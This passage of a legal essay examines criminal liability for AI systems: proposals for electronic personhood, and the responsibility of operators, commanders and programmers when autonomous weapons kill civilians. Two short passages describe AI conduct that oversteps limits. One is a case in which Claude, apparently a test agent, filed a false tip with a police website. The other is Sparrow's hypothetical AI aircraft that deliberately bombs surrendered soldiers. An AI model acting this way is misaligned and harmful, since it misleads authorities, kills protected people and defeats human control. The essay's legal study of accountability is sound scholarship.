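If no human has committed an offence, one might try to hold the program itself responsible. Electronic personhood, a proposed legal status, would let a machine bear certain rights or duties. The European Parliament revived the debate in 2017 by recommending this status for advanced robots, mainly so that injured people would have someone to claim compensation from.

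Beck set out a practical version in 2013, which Kızılırmak summarises. Programmers, manufacturers, sellers and users would pay into a fund according to the machine's risk, use and autonomy, and the machine's own activities could add to it. If nobody could prove human fault, the fund would pay for damage that the machine had clearly caused. A public register would give each electronic person a number, so that anyone dealing with it could assess the risk.

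In her 2018 chapter, Beck sees no great technical obstacle to creating an electronic person. She had already argued, in the context of civil law, that software agents decide too much for themselves to be mere tools of their users. Her doubts are about what society expects from whoever is responsible. That person or entity must be able to "respond" for a wrong. A human response may help the victim come to terms with what happened, and society also needs someone to answer for the violation. Beck thinks this requires some kind of freedom, at least from external force. She does not rule out electronic persons, but wants society to consider how they would affect its ideas of identity and autonomy before the law creates them.

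The fund would help the investors who lost money through the trading program, but it would not make anyone guilty. Beck says that electronic personhood need not protect people whose own guilt a court can prove, and in 2020 she called punishing machines politically unimaginable for the foreseeable future.

### Objections to a guilty program

Kızılırmak accepts that there may be practical reasons for the status but doubts that it would work. Someone would have to decide which programs qualify, and the candidates range from simple internet cookies to large neural networks. People can also copy, divide and merge software. If the bank runs a thousand copies of its trading program and changes half of them overnight, it is unclear how many electronic persons there are and which of them manipulated the price. Registering the software would not settle this if it kept changing afterwards.

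Supporters often point to companies, which are legal persons without bodies or minds. Kızılırmak replies that companies act through human beings, whereas a program may act without any identifiable person behind it. The comparison is especially weak in Germany, which does not impose criminal punishment even on companies. Manufacturers might also blame the program and escape responsibility. A fund might make them less careful, since it would pay for harm they could have prevented.

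Some of Kızılırmak's other arguments depend on the state of technology, including one that draws on studies from 2024 and 2025 that questioned whether language models really reason. These arguments are weaker, and Kızılırmak admits to having reconsidered the matter as the systems improved. But the problem of identifying a program that people can copy at will remains even as the program becomes more capable.

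Simmler and Markwalder are more open to the idea of a guilty robot. They argue that society constructs blame through social interaction, so a robot could become criminally responsible if people came to regard it as a suitable bearer of responsibility, which they think may well happen one day. Their argument nevertheless counts against making robots criminally responsible by statute now, because a legal label alone would not make people see a program as blameworthy. They also cite Müller's objection that electronic personhood is a "legal trick" for creating a target for compensation claims. Electronic personhood might work in civil law, but criminal law requires proof of fault.

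Electronic personhood would add nothing in the darknet case. The artists were known, they had set up the purchases, and the prosecutor could examine their conduct directly. A fund would also have had no injured buyer or seller to compensate.

In the police case, a fund could pay for the time officers wasted on the tip. To convict, a court would have to find that Claude knew the tip was false, and lawyers would need a new account of what it means for a program to know something. Even then, the court could do little except order Anthropic to change or withdraw the model, which a regulator could do without convicting anyone. A rule, backed by fines, that companies must keep test agents away from live police websites would deal with the carelessness more directly. It would also fit Beck's view that public law should set the conditions for using such systems.

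## Autonomous weapons and responsibility for unlawful killing

An autonomous weapon, unlike a self-driving car, may be working as intended when it kills someone. Soldiers who kill enemy fighters in war usually commit no crime, but the law of war protects civilians and enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Attackers must distinguish these people from lawful targets. If a weapon chooses its own targets and attacks someone the law protects, a person may be held responsible for an unlawful attack that nobody ordered.

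### Beck on drones and autonomous weapons

The published contents list of Beck's 2017 chapter does not show its position on weapons, but she has written about the subject elsewhere. She was one of five editors of *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), which came out of a 2014 workshop near Florence. In its concluding chapter, *Present futures* (2016), Bhuta, Beck and Geiß treat these weapons as not yet existing and their definition as disputed. Soon it was less certain that none existed. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, recounts in *Are programmers in or 'out of' control?* (2022) that a drone called the Kargu-2 may have been active in Libya in 2020, allegedly programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

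Beck's 2018 slides list self-driving cars and autonomous weapons as cases in which people may hand decisions over completely to machines. Her example of a human in the loop is the drone pilot who presses the button. According to *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), by the German parliament's technology assessment office, armies want to go further because a remote-controlled drone loses time while data travel to the operator and the operator decides. An autonomous weapon avoids both delays. Part of its military advantage therefore comes from removing the operator, whose conduct a court would examine first.

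Beck and Barlag's *Humanity in War?* (2024) uses a scale of human control over weapons by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the lowest level, a human chooses the target. At the next two, the machine suggests several targets, or picks one and waits for approval. Above those, it attacks unless a human objects, and at the highest level nobody can intervene. Beck and Barlag add that even then, someone has switched the weapon on.

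Beck and Barlag focus mainly on the middle of the scale. One of their examples is Lavender, an Israeli system that searches large amounts of data for possible human targets. The Israeli military insists that Lavender only assists analysts. Beck and Barlag reply that nobody can expect those analysts to review its results extensively, so it may still influence decisions to kill.

### The operator

Suppose a German unit abroad sends an armed drone over a valley to find the mortar crews that have been shelling its base. The drone's software misidentifies four farmers carrying irrigation pipes as a mortar crew. It shows the operator a blurred picture and gives her ten seconds to approve the attack. She approves it, and the drone kills the farmers.

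Germany defines war crimes in its Code of Crimes against International Law of 2002. Section 11 punishes anyone who directs a military attack against civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. The section does not mention negligence, so the usual German rule applies and the offence requires intent. Under German law, someone who is unaware of a fact that belongs to the offence lacks intent. The operator knew she was attacking people but believed they were fighters, so she has committed no war crime, even if she looked at the picture carelessly.

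The answer could change if she noticed that the tubes might be pipes and approved the attack anyway. Under the law of war, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. An operator who saw a real possibility that the men were farmers, and accepted it, arguably had intent. The threshold is higher for another offence in section 11, which covers attacks that cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. For that offence, the attacker must have been certain that the attack would cause such harm.

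German prosecutors have investigated a similar mistake made without an autonomous weapon. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, Afghanistan, and the strike killed many civilians. The Federal Prosecutor General closed the investigation in April 2010 after concluding that Klein had believed only insurgents were at the tankers. A person's false belief about a target can thus lead to the same result as a machine's false classification.

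The operator might still be guilty of negligent killing under the ordinary Criminal Code, which also applies to German soldiers serving abroad. Prosecutors would have to show that she failed to take precautions that were feasible at the time. But if the attack complied with the law of war despite the mistake, the killing was lawful. In the Kunduz case, the prosecutor regarded the order as permissible given what Klein knew, which also ruled out ordinary homicide charges.

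Beck and Barlag fear that the law will be too harsh on operators. In their view, current law normally makes the last human involved responsible, because that person approved the attack or failed to stop it. Pressing the button is enough for causation, and time pressure has no bearing on intent. Operators also know that they will have to justify overruling the machine if it turns out to have been right.

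Their argument does not fit an operator who sincerely trusted the classification, because she never intended to attack civilians. It is more convincing for an operator who had doubts but approved the attack under pressure. Her conduct may meet the definition of a war crime even though she had little choice.

Beck and Barlag want a further condition in such cases, meaningful human control, before a court attributes the machine's decision to a person. They draw on the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, who requires among other things that operators know how the weapon works and can predict its behaviour, limit its mission and interrupt it. Beck and Barlag add that the operator must be able to understand the machine's suggestions, which someone with a blurred picture and ten seconds to decide could hardly do.

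This protects the operator, but it could also reward an army for giving its operators less control. If ten seconds is too short for the operator to be responsible, a court should ask who chose that length of time.

### The commander

That person may be the commander, who also chose to use the drone in a valley with farms. A commander who knew that the software could not tell pipes from mortars, and accepted that it would attack farmers, could be guilty under section 11 as a perpetrator. Intent would be much harder to prove from a general error rate. Launching the drone looks like acceptance of attacks on civilians if the software is wrong about half its targets, but software that is wrong once in a thousand times may be more reliable than the soldiers it replaces.

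German law also holds commanders responsible for crimes committed by others. Under section 4, a superior who fails to prevent a subordinate from committing an offence under the Code faces the same punishment as the subordinate. This again requires intent.

Section 14 punishes a military commander who fails, even through carelessness, to supervise a subordinate properly, if the subordinate then commits an offence under the Code that the commander could have foreseen and prevented. The maximum sentence is five years for an intentional failure and three years for a negligent one. The provision was section 13 until 2017, when a new provision on the crime of aggression took that number.

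The commander's carelessness is not punishable under section 14, although the provision seems to fit the farmers' case, because it depends on someone else's intentional crime. The drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit an offence. The operator is a subordinate, but she acted without intent and so committed no offence under the Code. International law has a similar structure. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) lists the existence of a crime among the elements of command responsibility, along with effective control, the commander's actual or constructive knowledge, and a failure to prevent or punish.

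Under the Code, a commander can thus go to prison for carelessly failing to supervise a murderous soldier, but not for carelessly launching an unreliable weapon. The commander could still be convicted of negligent killing under the ordinary Criminal Code, but only if the attack is likewise shown to have broken the law of war. Parliament could close the gap in the Code by making it an offence to supervise an autonomous weapon carelessly. It would have to define the commander's duties, such as checking test results for the terrain and recalling the weapon when civilians enter the area.

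### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that no one could fairly be held responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does. His premise is that fighting justly requires someone who can answer for the deaths. In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

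Sparrow then considers who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took the risk. They also cannot control the choices of a machine that learns from experience, so they are no more responsible for those choices than parents are for children who have left their care. The commander could accept responsibility, as commanders do for artillery shells that may miss. But the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the commander's orders determine whom it attacks, and the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

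Sparrow's argument is weakest on the commander. It seems fair to hold a commander who decides to send out a weapon whose behavior nobody can predict responsible for the risk. To maintain that there is a responsibility gap, Sparrow has to say that responsibility for a risk is less than responsibility for the resulting deaths. That is plausible for a war crime, which would label the commander as someone who attacked civilians, but less so for negligent killing, where the law blames people for deaths because they took an improper risk.

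Sparrow's gap also differs from Beck's diffusion of responsibility. Diffusion worsens as more people contribute. Sparrow's problem would exist even if a single officer had written the software, trained it and launched the drone, because the machine's choice would still come between that officer and the deaths. The two arguments overlap where Beck suggests that a machine's share in a decision may break the chain of attribution. But Beck treats this as a case-by-case question, and she names programmers and producers as people who may be responsible when the last human in the chain is not. Sparrow's argument would rule out holding them responsible for any weapon that is autonomous enough.

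### The programmer

Bo gives the best answer to the claim that programmers are too remote. Her test is whether a programmer could understand and foresee the risk, and whether preventing it was part of that programmer's job. If so, the programmer's control does not end when the code is finished, because decisions made in programming the weapon affect how it behaves on the battlefield.

In the farmers' case, responsibility would depend largely on why the software made its mistake. If a programmer designed it to treat any long tube on a shoulder as a mortar, Bo would consider that programmer responsible. If an outside company had wrongly labelled photographs of pipes in the training data, she probably would not, since the programmer might have been unable to foresee the error. The same applies to enemy tactics that change after the weapon enters service. For deliberate deception, such as disguised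 targets or false data, she asks whether the programmer could have anticipated the attack and protected the weapon against it.

The 2024 book chapter version of her paper adds that programmers may one day know enough about the reliability of their data to have duties of diligence regarding it. It assumes that they do not yet know enough. That assumption becomes harder to defend as experience with such systems grows.

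Bo also deals with an obstacle that does not arise with cars. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, but the programmer may have written the code in peacetime. She replies that programmers may update the software during the conflict, and that their control continues while armies use the weapon. The argument about updates is stronger, because a programmer who changes the target recognition during a war knows what the change is for, while one who finished the work years earlier may not have known of any conflict.

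Bo's account helps answer Beck's worry about the diffusion of responsibility among many contributors, because it divides responsibility by function. A court asks which risk materialised and whose task it was to prevent it, so it does not have to find one person who controlled everything. But this works only if the developers divided their tasks clearly. If the programmers assumed that the army's lawyers would check the target categories, and the lawyers assumed that the programmers had done so, the farmers' deaths may fall outside both groups' duties. Bo calls "programmer" a simplification for the many people who develop a weapon.

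Control does not replace intent either. Bo points out that there is no war crime of negligently attacking civilians. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial risk, as sufficient for indiscriminate attacks. It is disputed whether recklessness would be enough at the International Criminal Court. A programmer who delivered software knowing that it confused pipes with mortars might therefore be guilty, but one who never tested it would not be.

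Bo concludes that a programmer's negligence in war cannot lead to criminal responsibility. That is right for war crimes, but a German prosecutor could still consider a charge of negligent killing under ordinary law, at least if the programmer worked in Germany. Such a case would raise the same problems of foreseeability and proof as one involving a self-driving car, and the evidence may also be secret or in a war zone.

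### State responsibility or a new offence

According to a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, states have two options. They can accept that no person will be criminally responsible and instead hold the state that used the weapon responsible, which does not require intent, or they can create liability for negligence in international criminal law. McDougall (2019) reviewed the debate and finds that scholars disagree about the accountability gap largely because they start from different assumptions. McDougall does not expect international criminal law to provide the solution.

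State responsibility doesn't require anyone to identify the careless person, which is an advantage. But victims may still get nothing, because claims under international law generally belong to states. Relatives of people killed at Kunduz sued Germany for damages, and the Federal Court of Justice rejected their claims in 2016.

A negligence offence would apply more directly to the commander and the programmer, but it risks making the operator the scapegoat, as Beck warns. Legislators could reduce that risk by tying the offence to the decisions that determine how much control an operator has, such as approving the weapon, setting its time limits and choosing where to use it.

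### International negotiations in late 2026

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, though states have discussed them for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 their expert group adopted guiding principles. Beck and Barlag cite these for the idea that people and machines should interact "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The group later received a mandate to draft elements of a possible instrument and report to the convention's review conference, due in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

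Many governments want more than principles. Speakers at Austria's conference on autonomous weapons strongly called for a legally binding instrument, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that the aim was to have an instrument by 2026, but that geopolitical tensions made consensus difficult.

At a meeting in November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Voice of America (November 2026) reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*.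 "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Unlike the 2024 agreement, this one did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front*, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Even a written promise of human involvement would do little to resolve the farmers' case, because a human operator saw the picture and approved the attack. Under Beck and Barlag's condition, she must also have had the time, information and power to refuse. A treaty could require states to provide these, and national courts could then use its rules to judge whether the people who designed and approved the system had taken enough care.
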